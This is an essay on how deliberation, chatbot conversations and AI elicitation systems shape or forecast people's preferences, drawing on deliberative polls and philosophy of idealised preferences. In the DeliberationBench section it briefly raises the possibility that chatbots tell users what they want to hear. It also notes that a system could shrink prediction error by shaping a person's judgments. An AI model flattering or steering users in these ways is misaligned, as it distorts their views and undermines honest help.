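This can't happen if everyone's ranking is single-peaked along the same line. Here the line runs from no charge, through a charge with exemptions, to a charge on every car. A resident's ranking is single-peaked if she likes options less the further they lie from her favourite in either direction. Ranking the three options in the order just given meets this condition. A resident who most wants no charge but thinks any charge should apply to everybody breaks it, because she ranks exemptions last. When everyone's ranking is single-peaked along this line, the favourite of the resident in the middle beats every other option in a head-to-head vote.

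List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether deliberation brings groups closer to this pattern. Their measure is

$$S = \frac{m}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of participants and $m$ is the largest number whose rankings are single-peaked along any one ordering of the options. They calculated it before and after deliberation for 13 issues from nine deliberative polls in the United States, Britain and Australia.

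On average, $S$ rose by 0.10. It rose by 0.14 on issues that had received little public attention, such as how Texas utilities should meet demand for electricity, and by 0.12 on the broader goals of those utilities. It didn't rise on three prominent issues, such as whether Australia should become a republic, perhaps because people had already heard them debated for years. The increase was larger among participants who knew more at the end (0.15) than among those who knew less (0.05).

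People did not generally come to agree on the best option. An index of agreement on first choices fell slightly on average and rose on only four of the 13 issues. Participants came to see the choice in similar terms but still wanted different things.

The data also show people forming preferences for the first time, although List and colleagues don't stress this. In one Texas poll on electricity policy, only 149 of 232 participants gave a single first choice before the weekend, compared with 224 afterwards. The other 83 had presumably tied two or more options or left the question blank. Under the paper's definition, only someone with a single favourite can be single-peaked, so $S$ can rise just because more people have one. Among people with a favourite, the share who fitted the common line fell from 63% (94 of 149) to 58% (129 of 224). Counting only people with a favourite also removes the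 increase in three of the other five Texas polls on electricity policy.

When residents of New Haven, Connecticut, discussed whether nearby towns should share property-tax revenue, the proportion of people with a favourite option whose rankings fitted a common ordering of the options along a line rose from 57% to 82%. At least on unfamiliar issues, deliberation seems to give many undecided people a favourite, and sometimes a shared way of comparing the options. A shared line would make rankings easier to forecast, because a resident whose ranking fits the line and whose favourite lies at one end of it can rank the rest in only one way.

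### When discussion drives people further apart

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein expects many discussions to make people more extreme. His "law of group polarization", as summarised by Fishkin and colleagues, builds on earlier research with small groups, and he later extended it from juries to citizens in general. He says this happens because a group that leans one way will mostly hear arguments for that side, and because its members will compare themselves with one another and drift towards what the group seems to favour.

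The first cause can operate even if everyone listens carefully. Suppose five drivers who oppose the car charge meet in a pub. Each knows two arguments against it that the others haven't heard, and all five know the same argument in favour. If they share everything they know, each goes home with ten arguments against the charge and one for it. Nobody has behaved unreasonably, but all five now have more reason to oppose the charge.

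Deliberating in groups that mix the two sides might also entrench people's views. Research on motivated reasoning has found that partisans tend to argue against evidence they dislike and accept evidence that suits them.

Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll removes the conditions that produce these effects. The briefing document and the panels give arguments on both sides, random assignment mixes the groups, and private questionnaires reduce the pressure to conform. Participants also have to give reasons to people who disagree with them, and earlier research suggests that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgements.

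The results from Dallas support this reply, but they don't refute Sunstein, because most political conversation has none of these safeguards. The undecided resident might reach opposite views depending on whether she spent her weekend in a moderated group or in the pub with the five drivers. A prediction of what she would think "after discussion" therefore needs to specify the kind of discussion.

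### Who chooses the arguments and who does the talking

The organisers of a deliberative poll have a lot of influence over it because they choose the proposals and decide what goes into the briefing document. No committee can choose the briefing material from a neutral position. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please*, a journalist's account of a deliberative poll on democratic reform, describes how a panel of liberal and conservative political scientists compiled the list of proposals. The journalist doubts that political scientists should have the final say on that list.

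Some evidence suggests that the briefing document alone does not account for people's changes of opinion. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. In the New Haven poll, half the participants discussed tax sharing first and the other half discussed the local airport first. List and colleagues report that people's rankings on tax sharing moved closer to a common line largely or entirely while their own group was discussing it. But moderators use the briefing document as their agenda, so a one-sided selection of arguments in it could still shape the discussion.

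In Dallas, participants moved left on immigration and right on the economy, which makes a general political slant in the materials less likely. The materials could still have slanted left on immigration and right on the economy.

Confident speakers could have a similar influence. Moderators try to draw everyone in, stop anyone from dominating, and avoid revealing their own opinions. Over 90% of participants in Dallas strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. This suggests the moderators stayed neutral, but it doesn't measure the influence of talkative participants.

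With about 40 small groups, one forceful person affects only a fortieth of the participants, and the effects of several such people may cancel out in the overall average. They won't cancel out if the people who talk most tend to hold similar views. For the resident, who would sit in just one group, the other members could matter a great deal.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether talking to an AI model changes people's views in the same way as a deliberative poll. It used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, including America in One Room. Just over half the proposals concerned how chatbots should behave, and the rest concerned democratic reform, climate, and tax or benefits.

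The researchers recruited 4,088 people in the United States, asked them to rate proposals on one topic, and assigned each person at random to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the proposals with the model. The other quarter had a conversation about travel, to show whether using a chatbot or answering the questions twice would shift people's views. The discussions lasted about ten minutes on average. Everyone then rated the proposals again.

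For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in their experiment with the average change in the original poll. The two were positively correlated, both for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). This match is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the p-values don't measure how close it is. The people who had talked about travel showed no such correlation (p = 0.46 and 0.26). The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though users rated some much more enjoyable or accurate than others.

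The standard deviation of people's answers, which measures how far they lie from the average, grew by about 0.1 on the 10-point scale after the chatbot conversations, whereas it had shrunk by 0.13 in the polls. The difference in growth between people who discussed the proposals and those who discussed travel was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so the growth may have little to do with what people discussed. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but didn't clearly change in the chatbot experiment.

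Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear more often than political opponents would have, though they did not test this. If so, a chatbot that agrees with its user is somewhat like the five drivers in the pub. The average view can still move in the same direction as in a poll while people on opposite sides move further apart.

The researchers don't want developers to train models to score well on their comparison. A model could produce the same average shifts without giving anyone a good reason to change their mind. For example, developers could train a model to turn people against government bonds for newborns because participants in Dallas turned against them. A model might also have a better influence than the poll did, by supplying a fact that the briefing document left out, and training it to match the poll would then penalise it for the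 difference. The polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because too much had changed since 2019.

### Predicting how a group will shift

Real people did the talking and the rating in this experiment, and no model predicted the results. But the experiment does suggest there is a pattern to predict. A ten-minute chat is very different from a weekend in a hotel, so if both tend to move average opinion the same way, the shifts probably depend partly on the arguments and not just on who took part.

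In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether language models can predict the results of social science experiments. According to La Nueva España's *Inteligencia artificial y encuestas electorales*, GPT-4 usually predicted which persuasive messages would work better, but it overestimated how much they would change people's responses, sometimes by a factor of two.

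An error of that size can reverse a decision. Suppose 42% of a city supports the car charge, and a model predicts that deliberation would raise this by 12 points, to 54%. If the true effect is half as large, support would reach only 48%. A model that gets the direction right could help organisers choose which arguments to test on real people, but the council couldn't rely on its forecast of a majority. Halving every prediction would help only if the model exaggerated every effect by the same factor.

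Researchers could instead have several language models deliberate and see where they end up. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, reports 1,980 runs in which groups of five AI agents answered surveys on topics from 12 real citizens' assemblies, with a discussion between the two surveys in two-thirds of the runs. The study compared the agents with 407 people from those assemblies, using a measure called the Deliberative Reason Index:

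$$\text{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p} \sum_{(i,j)} \left| \rho(C_i, C_j) - \rho(P_i, P_j) \right|$$

Here $C_i$ is how strongly person $i$ agrees with each consideration on a list, $P_i$ is her ranking of the policies, $\rho$ is the correlation between two people's answers, and $n_p$ is the number of pairs. Suppose two residents' answers have a correlation of 0.8 on the considerations but only 0.2 on the policies. As a group of two, they would score 1 − 2 × 0.6, or −0.2. They would score 1 if the two correlations were equal, whether both were 0.8 or both were −0.5, because their level of agreement about the policies would then match their level of agreement about the considerations.

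Human groups gained about 0.10 on this index through deliberation. The AI groups gained about 0.03 when their instructions spelled out the norms of good deliberation, but this effect was too uncertain to rely on. The AI groups did best on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and got worse on more contested ones, such as how the Swedish city of Uppsala should deal with begging. They also started with about a third of the diversity of the human groups, and their members moved slightly apart during deliberation, while people in the human groups moved closer together.

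This is weaker evidence about forecasting than it may seem. In the main runs, nobody told the agents whom to imitate, so the results show how the models' own answers change in a discussion. A smaller trial gave agents profiles built from the considerations of real participants. These agents' starting answers varied more than those of real assemblies, and the index still did not improve. The people in those assemblies had mostly come to agree more about policies, but the agents came to agree more only about considerations. The trial covered only 60 discussions, three topics and two models, so it doesn't rule out that better profiles would work, but it gives a council no reason to replace an assembly with a simulation.

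### Predicting where one person will end up

Even a perfect forecast of a group's average can say very little about any one member. Person $i$'s change in rating can be written as

$$\Delta_i = \bar{\Delta} + d_i$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change and $d_i$ is how far she departs from it. Suppose 523 people deliberate about the car charge. Their average support rises by 0.5 on a 10-point scale, and individual changes follow a bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of 2.5. The average is then quite precise, with a standard error of about 0.1, because the individual departures largely cancel out. A model that predicted a rise for everyone would be right about the group and right about only 58% of the people in it.

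Predicting $d_i$ requires information about the person. Fishkin and colleagues came close to testing this in their follow-up to America in One Room. They fitted a statistical model to the control group that used each person's September 2019 data, including age, income, party, policy score and opinions of Biden and Trump, to predict which of the two that person would choose in October 2020. The model fitted the control group closely, and they then applied it to the people who had deliberated.

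At most policy scores, the model's average prediction was about right, but participants who had started with scores between 3 and 5 were more likely to choose Biden than it predicted. The errors were largest between 4 and 5. Within this middle range, they were also larger for women and people without a college degree.

The model had learnt only from voters who had not deliberated, so its errors don't show how unpredictable these people are. A model fitted to deliberators might do better. An average error near zero can also hide large mistakes in both directions. But the pattern is a reason for caution when forecasting an undecided person's view. Committed partisans are easy to predict because they rarely switch, so a model can have a good overall record while failing on people in the middle. Language models have also predicted individuals' views poorly. Even digital twins given about 500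 of a person's answers reproduced differences between people only weakly, and they had to predict only what people thought at the time, not what they would think after deliberating.

Some of the change in a person's views may be impossible to predict from information about her alone. Because participants were randomly assigned to small groups, researchers could estimate how much. Among participants who gave similar answers in the first survey, they could check whether those in the same group ended up with more similar views than those in different groups. If so, the other group members influenced their views, and a model given data only about the individual could not have predicted that influence.

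A fair test of a forecasting agent would give it the first survey and ask it to predict each person's answers in the second. The agent should beat two simple guesses: that the person won't change their mind, and that they will move as much as the average member of their party. The researchers should report results separately for people who began with no view, since those are the people an agent would most need to forecast. On the usual 0-to-10 scale, a 5 could come from someone who has never thought about the charge, is torn, or has settled on a moderate position, so the first survey would also have to ask which of these is true.

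## Is there a fact about what a person would want after reflection?

A survey taken after people deliberate can show whether a forecast of their views was right, but no such survey is possible if the resident never gets her weekend of discussion. An agent that votes for the charge with exemptions because she "would have come round to it" is relying on an idealised preference, which is what a person would prefer under better conditions, such as full information and time to reflect. Since at least 1874, when Henry Sidgwick discussed the idea, philosophers have debated whether such preferences determine what is good for someone. The debate matters to the agent because it can predict her considered view only if she has one.

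### Why look past what someone wants now

The simplest reason is that people get facts wrong. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands Fred box A has done what he asked without helping him.

A preference can also be suspect even when the person has made no factual mistake. The philosopher Jon Elster called preferences adaptive when they have adjusted to what a person can get. His *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they must be sour. Suppose the resident once wanted a night bus to work, but the city never ran one and over the years she stopped wanting it. She now says she prefers to drive, and an agent that learns this preference will ask the council for cheaper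 parking.

Elster objected to adaptation that happens without the person noticing. In his view, someone who deliberately trains herself to want what she can have still controls her desires. He also distinguished adaptation from learning. If the resident preferred driving because she had tried a night bus and hated it, she would still prefer driving when the city offered her one. If she had only adapted to having no bus, her preference would tend to reverse once one was running.

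Martha Nussbaum thinks we can't discredit a preference just by showing that it adapted to circumstances. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) she notes that children who want to fly like birds soon drop the wish, and are probably better off for it. She worries when people come to accept going without something everyone is entitled to, such as health or physical safety. She describes women in southern India who lacked clean water and enough food but didn't consider themselves malnourished until a government programme encouraged them to question their situation.

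In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that are bad for flourishing, and is one we would expect to change in better conditions. Khader doesn't assume that people with such preferences can't think for themselves. A woman who eats less than her husband may be making a reasonable choice among bad options, so outsiders who suspect adaptation should discuss it with her rather than overrule her.

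By these standards the resident's preference for driving probably stands, since she can flourish without a night bus. It would be more worrying if she had grown so used to her son's asthma attacks that she no longer thought to ask for clean air. More facts might not change her mind, because she could know them all and still have stopped hoping for it. Anyone who wants to idealise her preferences has to decide whether to improve only her information or also her sense of what is possible.

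### Better conditions, according to Brandt, Railton and Yudkowsky

Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) calls a desire rational if it would survive, or be produced by, "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant available information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Available information means roughly the accepted science of the person's time, together with what public evidence and logic support. Any change in desire must come from the information alone, without help from rewards, threats or an admired speaker. If the resident's dislike of the charge faded once she had gone over the traffic figures and her own budget enough times, it was not rational in Brandt's sense.

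A well-informed person's wants can be a poor guide for someone less informed. In a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film. She has good reason to look up when it starts, but her fully informed self would already know and so wouldn't want to check.

Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by treating the informed self as an adviser. On his account, a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want or pursue if she considered her situation with full and vivid information about herself and her circumstances, and made no errors in thinking or in choosing means to her ends. In one of his examples, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead.

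Yudkowsky's proposal is about what a very powerful AI should do for humanity as a whole. The AI would work out what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would act where these predictions converge and people's wishes agree. People's wishes would also determine which of their desires the AI extrapolates and how it interprets the result.

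If Fred knew more, he would ask for box B. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill a man called Steve. Fred tells himself that he would be protecting others, but he really hates Steve, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI would leave the killing out of Fred's extrapolated wishes because he would not want it if he were more the person he wishes he were.

Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. It has spread if it could easily come out in several different ways. It has muddle if the person's wishes conflict, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. When spread and muddle are too high, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. He calls these measures provisional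 and presents the paper as a snapshot of his plans in May 2004.

As crazy88 and the co-author point out, Railton was defining what is good for a person, so his account needs a plausible answer in every case. An AI that extrapolates people's wishes is trying to find out what they value, and its method could be useful even if it were sometimes wrong. The agent voting on Monday is in a similar position.

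### Does an improved desire need a right answer to aim at?

In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who bases a person's good on her desires should want to idealise them. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) explains Enoch's comparison with a watch. We replace a flat battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery couldn't make the reading wrong. Likewise, if a person's desires make things good for her, idealised desires seem to have nothing to be more accurate about.

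Sobel replies that she is given information so that her desire will be a response to what the option is really like. He compares this to finding out which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would have that person cleanse her palate between flavours and would vary the order, in case the taste of toothpaste spoiled whichever came first. The tester can plan this without knowing which flavour ought to win.

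This answer works well for Fred's boxes and for ice cream, because a person who tries one flavour and then drinks a glass of water has much the same tastes as before. But learning about a different way of life, or accepting an argument, can change the tastes she would use to judge the next way of life or argument.

### Can one adviser judge every life?

Sobel raised a version of this problem in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). As crazy88 and the co-author reconstruct his argument, some lives can only be judged by living them, and living one can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. An adviser who had spent forty years in a monastery could hardly approach a career in advertising with an open mind.

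The most plausible remedy is to give the adviser amnesia after each life and restore all the memories at the end. But remembering the monastery alongside thousands of other lives is different from living there, so the adviser may still misjudge it. The process might also drive the adviser mad. And an adviser used to perfect knowledge might find an ordinary life so limited that the person living it seemed better off dead, much as someone might judge life after a brain injury by comparison with life before it.

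Sobel also objected that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has a different adviser at each age, and these advisers may disagree. Crazy88 and the co-author suggest combining their views through a parliament. A computer would simulate many versions of the person, starting from different moments and developing along different paths, and some of these versions would vote and trade with one another. This makes amnesia unnecessary because no version has to live more than one life, but it also means that no member has the experience to compare her life with all the others. Somebody must also choose the members, and choosing at random could produce "a vote by the mad" if most paths led to insanity.

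Connie Rosati made two further objections in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review. An adviser needs empathy to understand how someone's bluntness feels to others. A blunt person without empathy may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order it merely because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would. Rosati also doubted that such an adviser could exist. Anyone able to appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of indifference from the inside would have to be too changeable to have a stable personality from which to prefer either.

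Norlin thinks this shows that the adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that Rosati's arguments apply only if the adviser must know everything about the options, so they might not apply to an adviser who knew only what the person herself could know. Beaulieu (1997) replies to Rosati that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her. On that view, a blunt person who wishes she were kinder has a reason to listen to a kinder version of herself.

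The worry about comparing whole lives is weaker for a car charge than for a decision to emigrate or have children, because the resident only needs to imagine a few years of bills and cleaner air. But Rosati's point about authority still applies. An adviser who had vividly imagined every asthma attack in the city might care so much about other people's children that they favoured charging every car. The resident could reasonably question this adviser's authority on the grounds that the adviser had become a different person.

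### The same two arguments in a different order

An adviser could face a similar difficulty after hearing just two arguments. Suppose a person's support for the charge is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Each argument also has a position on the scale. She accepts an argument only if its position is within 3 points of hers, and then moves halfway towards it. If her position is $x$ and the argument's is $a$, her new position is

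$$x' = \begin{cases} \dfrac{x + a}{2} & \text{if } |a - x| \le 3 \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If she hears the argument at 8 first, it is exactly 3 points away, so she accepts it and moves to 6.5. The argument at 2 is then 4.5 points away, and she rejects it. If she hears the argument at 2 first, she moves to 3.5 and rejects the one at 8 because it is now too far away.

| Order | After the first argument | After the second argument |
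|---|---|---|
| 8, then 2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 2, then 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

She hears the same arguments and follows the same rule both times, but ends up mildly in favour in one case (6.5) and mildly against in the other (3.5). If she keeps going over both arguments, as Brandt's procedure might require, the gap widens. She moves to 7.25 and on towards 8 in the first case, and to 2.75 and on towards 2 in the second.

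An ice-cream tester would vary the order and average the results. Here the average is 5, which is where she started. The tester could also try to undo the first argument's influence before presenting the second, but this would mean making her forget an argument she had just accepted.

The toy model shows that the end point of reflection can depend on the order of the arguments, even when a person has all the information and follows her own rule perfectly. It doesn't show that real people behave this way. The result also depends on the numbers chosen. With a limit of 3 points, order matters only for someone who starts at exactly 5. If she started at 5.1, she would reject the argument at 2 in either order and end at 6.55. If she started at 4.9, she would reject the one at 8 in either order and end at 3.45. With a limit of 4 points, order would matter for anyone who started between 4 and 6.

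The order would not matter if she gave equal weight to her starting position and to each argument, since she would end at 5 either way. Someone who weighs both arguments together might reason more like this. To find out how real people behave, researchers could randomly vary the order of arguments in a deliberation and survey the participants months later. Comparing only group averages could hide an order effect, because shifts in opposite directions would cancel out.

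Small differences in the numbers also matter for forecasting. An agent that mistook a 4.9 for a 5.1 would get the wrong answer about her, and people's ratings of the same thing often shift by more than 0.2 from one occasion to the next.

### Who decides which procedure counts?

Order is only one of the details that someone has to specify. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that there are many ways to idealise a person, and that nothing in the world makes one of them right. There may well be a fact about what the resident would think after a particular weekend with particular people, but that doesn't settle which weekend reveals what she really wants.

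One of his examples is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. Suppose an altruist learns that it would convert her too. She now regards reading it as brainwashing, but afterwards she would call it enlightening. On this kind of account, the right procedure determines what is valuable for her, so she can't ask which judgment is true independently of any procedure.

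Carlsmith considers whether the facts alone could determine which procedure to use, perhaps one that requires full information. He doubts that a being who knew everything would be much like him. He pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing around tiny mirrors for reasons he can't grasp. Even with full information, a person would also still have to decide how to weigh one value against another. If the resident can't work out from some facts about traffic how much her wages matter compared with her son's breathing, it is unclear why she could work it out from all of them.

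The right procedure could instead be the one her own attitudes favour. But she may be as torn about how to decide as she is about the charge, and if her current attitudes determine which procedure is right, she can never be mistaken about it. Asking which procedure she would choose after idealisation is circular, like using the best voting system to decide which voting system is best. Her approval of a procedure after going through it isn't enough either, because successful brainwashing would also produce approval.

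This argument is persuasive against the idea that every question has a single idealised answer. It is much weaker support for the idea that all answers are equally good, which Carlsmith doesn't claim. People can be bald even though nobody can say exactly how much hair a person needs not to be bald. Similarly, Carlsmith expects hardly any of his plausible idealised selves to want to spend their lives eating bricks.

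He concludes that reflection involves choosing who to be, as well as finding out. This fits unformed preferences well. If the resident decides next week that her son's health matters more than the cost of driving, she may be forming that preference rather than uncovering one she already had. In that case, an agent that chose for her on Friday would not have discovered her answer.

### What an agent could still rely on

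An agent could settle for partial idealisation and correct only mistakes that the person would readily recognise. Yudkowsky recommends roughly this for people helping their friends. Someone helping their friend Fred shouldn't extrapolate his wishes past the point where he would readily agree, and should accept his decision if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. Yudkowsky thought a powerful AI needed different precautions, since simply obeying a dangerous wish after giving a warning wouldn't help Fred. The rule for friends seems the better model for a council vote.

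If the resident said "no" because she thought every proposal would charge night workers, the agent could tell her about the exemptions without having to imagine a superhuman adviser. She would still have to weigh money against cleaner air, and the agent would have to choose which facts to mention and in what order. Partial idealisation works best when one clear mistake explains a person's answer, as it does for Fred.

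The agent could also act only where different procedures agree. Suppose it could reliably simulate 100 versions of the resident's weekend, with different neighbours, speakers and orders of argument. She ends up favouring the charge with exemptions in 55 of them, no charge in 40, and a charge on every car in 5. The agent would have good grounds for not voting to charge every car, but much weaker grounds for claiming that she wants exemptions. Yudkowsky's proposal similarly requires less agreement to rule something out than to bring it about.

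The result would depend on which weekends the agent simulated. If the agent never included other night workers in them, the runs might agree only because nobody had mentioned those workers' problems. A hundred simulations from one language model could also agree because they all reflected the same bias in the model. Agreement is more convincing when the procedures differ in ways that might have changed the answer.

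The agent could also ask her to choose the procedure. She may have no view about the charge but a clear one about how to decide, such as following the advice of her son's doctor or accepting the result of a deliberative poll, which is a practical way to approximate a group's informed reflection. The agent would then give her some say without pretending she already has a preference. This won't help if she is equally unsure about the procedure, and she may agree to one without realising where it could lead.

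The resident's approval means more if she gives it beforehand, knows the likely outcomes, and can still reject the result. Carlsmith argues that even if every procedure led to the same idealised self, she wouldn't have to obey it. When a friend was distressed that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow that self. Likewise, the resident's simulated self can give her advice that she is free to reject. If she can't be reached before Monday, the agent should record that it based its vote on a forecast she has not approved.

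## How can a system ask about preferences that form in the asking?

If the resident picks up her phone before Monday, the agent can ask her about the car charge instead of forecasting her answer. But she has no view yet, so she will form one from whatever the agent's choice of questions brings to mind. Researchers have built several systems to help people in her position. Most of the methods date from before 2025, and most of the experiments used language models that are now well out of date, but newer projects still build on this work. The methods differ most in what they assume is already in her head when the conversation starts.

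### Learning by trying things out

The oldest method here doesn't involve questions at all. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study a person who finds out what she likes by trying options while a robot helps her. They start from the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines. A player faces several machines, or arms, and doesn't know their average payouts. She picks one in each round, and her regret is what she loses by not always picking the best:

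$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average payout of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the arm chosen in round $t$.

In the assistive version, the person suggests an arm based on what she has tried so far and how it went. The robot then pulls either that arm or another one. She experiences the reward, but the robot never observes it, so it has to work out what she likes from her suggestions.

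Suppose the resident is trying two ways of getting to work. She would enjoy 8 bus journeys in 10 and 6 drives in 10, but she doesn't know this. Her first drive goes well and her first bus is late. If she always picks whichever has the better record, she will never take the bus again, because its average stays at zero and driving's average can't fall that low. Over the next 50 journeys, she will enjoy about 10 fewer than if she had taken the bus. An assistant that assumes she knows her own tastes will see her drive every day and help her drive more.

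Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can get stuck in this way. If the person knows what she likes and only slips occasionally, the robot does well by pulling the arm she has suggested most often. But the same rule can leave both of them permanently stuck on an inferior arm if she is still learning and always picks the best arm so far. A better robot tries every arm occasionally, at a decreasing rate, and otherwise follows her most frequent suggestion. Its average regret per round approaches zero over time, as long as she suggests the arm with the best record more often than any other.

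The researchers also simulated 50 rounds with four arms that paid either 1 or 0, with simple algorithms in place of people. One algorithm repeats an arm after a payout and switches at random after a failure. It does badly alone because it abandons a good arm after one bad result. But the robot can tell from each suggestion whether the last pull paid off, and a robot trained to assist this algorithm reduced regret to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. Someone who chooses poorly can therefore be easier to help than someone who chooses well, if her reactions are easy to read.

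Whether the robot helped depended on what it assumed about the person. One simulated learner picked the arm with the best record 90% of the time and a random arm otherwise. A robot that modelled her this way added 2.13 to her total reward, while one that assumed her tastes were settled lowered it by 3.95. In a variant where the robot could either pull an arm itself or let her choose, it learned to try the arms evenly so that she could learn about them, watch what she picked, and then keep to her apparent favourite.

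No real people took part, which Chan and colleagues list as a major limitation. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) extended the model to people who dislike risk and let the robot observe the rewards. Their robot uses its knowledge of the person's risk aversion to remove that bias from the team's choices. It isn't obvious that a robot should always do this, since a resident who avoids an unreliable bus because she could lose her job isn't making a mistake.

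The bandit also assumes that each option has a fixed average reward for her and that she recognises the reward when she gets it, so her tastes exist from the start and she only has to discover them. That is plausible for a commute, which she can easily vary for weeks, but much less plausible for a car charge. Even if the council ran a trial, she would experience the charge once, for months, while her job and her son's health were changing too.

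### Five minutes of questions

When people can't sample the options, a system has to rely on conversation. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a language model interview people and then predict their judgements about new cases, a method they call generative active task elicitation. They tested three kinds of interview, in which the model made up examples for the person to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open questions such as what the person enjoys doing and why. In all three, the person's earlier answers influenced what the model asked next.

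The experiments had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of method and topic. The topics were which online articles a person would want to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what counts as a valid email address. GPT-4 interviewed some participants about their preferences, while others wrote a paragraph about them or, for the articles, labelled existing examples. After five minutes, everyone judged a set of new cases. GPT-4 read each person's interview, paragraph or labels and estimated the probability that the person would say "yes" to each case.

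By the end, the interviews had improved the predictions more than the written paragraphs had in 6 of 10 comparisons, and they did better in 7 of 10 on a measure that also rewarded fast improvement. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on all three subjects, though for the stolen loaf the samples were too small to rule out chance. People generally found the interviews no more tiring than writing, and often less tiring.

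Some participants described their own judgements poorly. One wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but then accepted one ending in ".edu". The concrete case revealed something the general rule had left out. The resident might likewise say that everybody should pay the charge, then balk when the agent mentions ambulance drivers.

Li and colleagues describe the goal as choosing a way of asking that minimises

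$$\alpha\, C(s) + \beta\, A\big(f, \hat{f}(s)\big)$$

where $s$ is the record of the conversation, $C$ is its cost in time and effort, $f$ stands for the person's judgements, $\hat{f}(s)$ for the model's predictions, and $A$ for the gap between the two. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each part counts.

In this formula, the person's judgements, $f$, do not depend on $s$, so they are the same whatever the system asks. If the conversation helps to form them, we should write $f_s$ instead, and the system can then shrink the gap either by learning her judgements better or by making them easier to predict.

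Li and colleagues checked for this danger. For each test case, they compared the share of "yes" answers among people the model had interviewed with the share among people who had written a paragraph. They saw no sign of a shift.

This is reassuring but fairly weak evidence. The groups were small, and shifts in opposite directions would cancel out in the shares. The people in the comparison group had also just put their preferences into words, which could have shaped their judgements too. In the later experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, ten-minute conversations with chatbots did move average opinion. Those chatbots discussed policy proposals with people rather than interviewing them, but an interview about a car charge could easily turn into that kind of discussion.

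### Suggesting reasons she hadn't considered

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) start from the view that people often construct their preferences, and try to help them do it well. Their system builds a personal reward model from a conversation. This approach assumes that a person has underlying values that reflection can turn into definite preferences.

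The conversation has two stages. The user names a value, such as respect, and the system shows her a few very different examples of a software agent's behaviour. She explains what is or isn't respectful about each. A language model then guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others she could consider. If this changes her mind, she revises her explanations.

In the second stage, the model looks for the example it finds hardest to classify. If it gives probability $p_1$ to "respectful" and $p_0$ to "disrespectful", its uncertainty is

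$$U = 1 - |p_1 - p_0|$$

An example with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 scores 0.96, while one with 0.95 and 0.05 scores 0.10, so the system asks her about the first. The language model then reads the whole conversation and judges new behaviour on her behalf.

In one study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo judged whether an agent picking apples behaved respectfully towards agents that owned neighbouring orchards. Their criteria differed widely. One cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others each used seven criteria. The reward models built for each person scored 68% on a measure where guessing gives 50%, and a version of the system without the reflective part scored 59%. A small neural network trained on 30 of the person's own labels also scored 59%, whereas the system's conversation with them had covered only four examples.

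The second study asked nine people what a self-driving car should do when every option would hurt somebody. Reflection raised accuracy from 53% to 65%, but a simple network trained on 30 labels per person reached 79%. The advantage of conversation over labels therefore depends on the task. The nine participants agreed with one another more than the apple judges had, and the network received a numerical summary of each dilemma, so it had less to learn.

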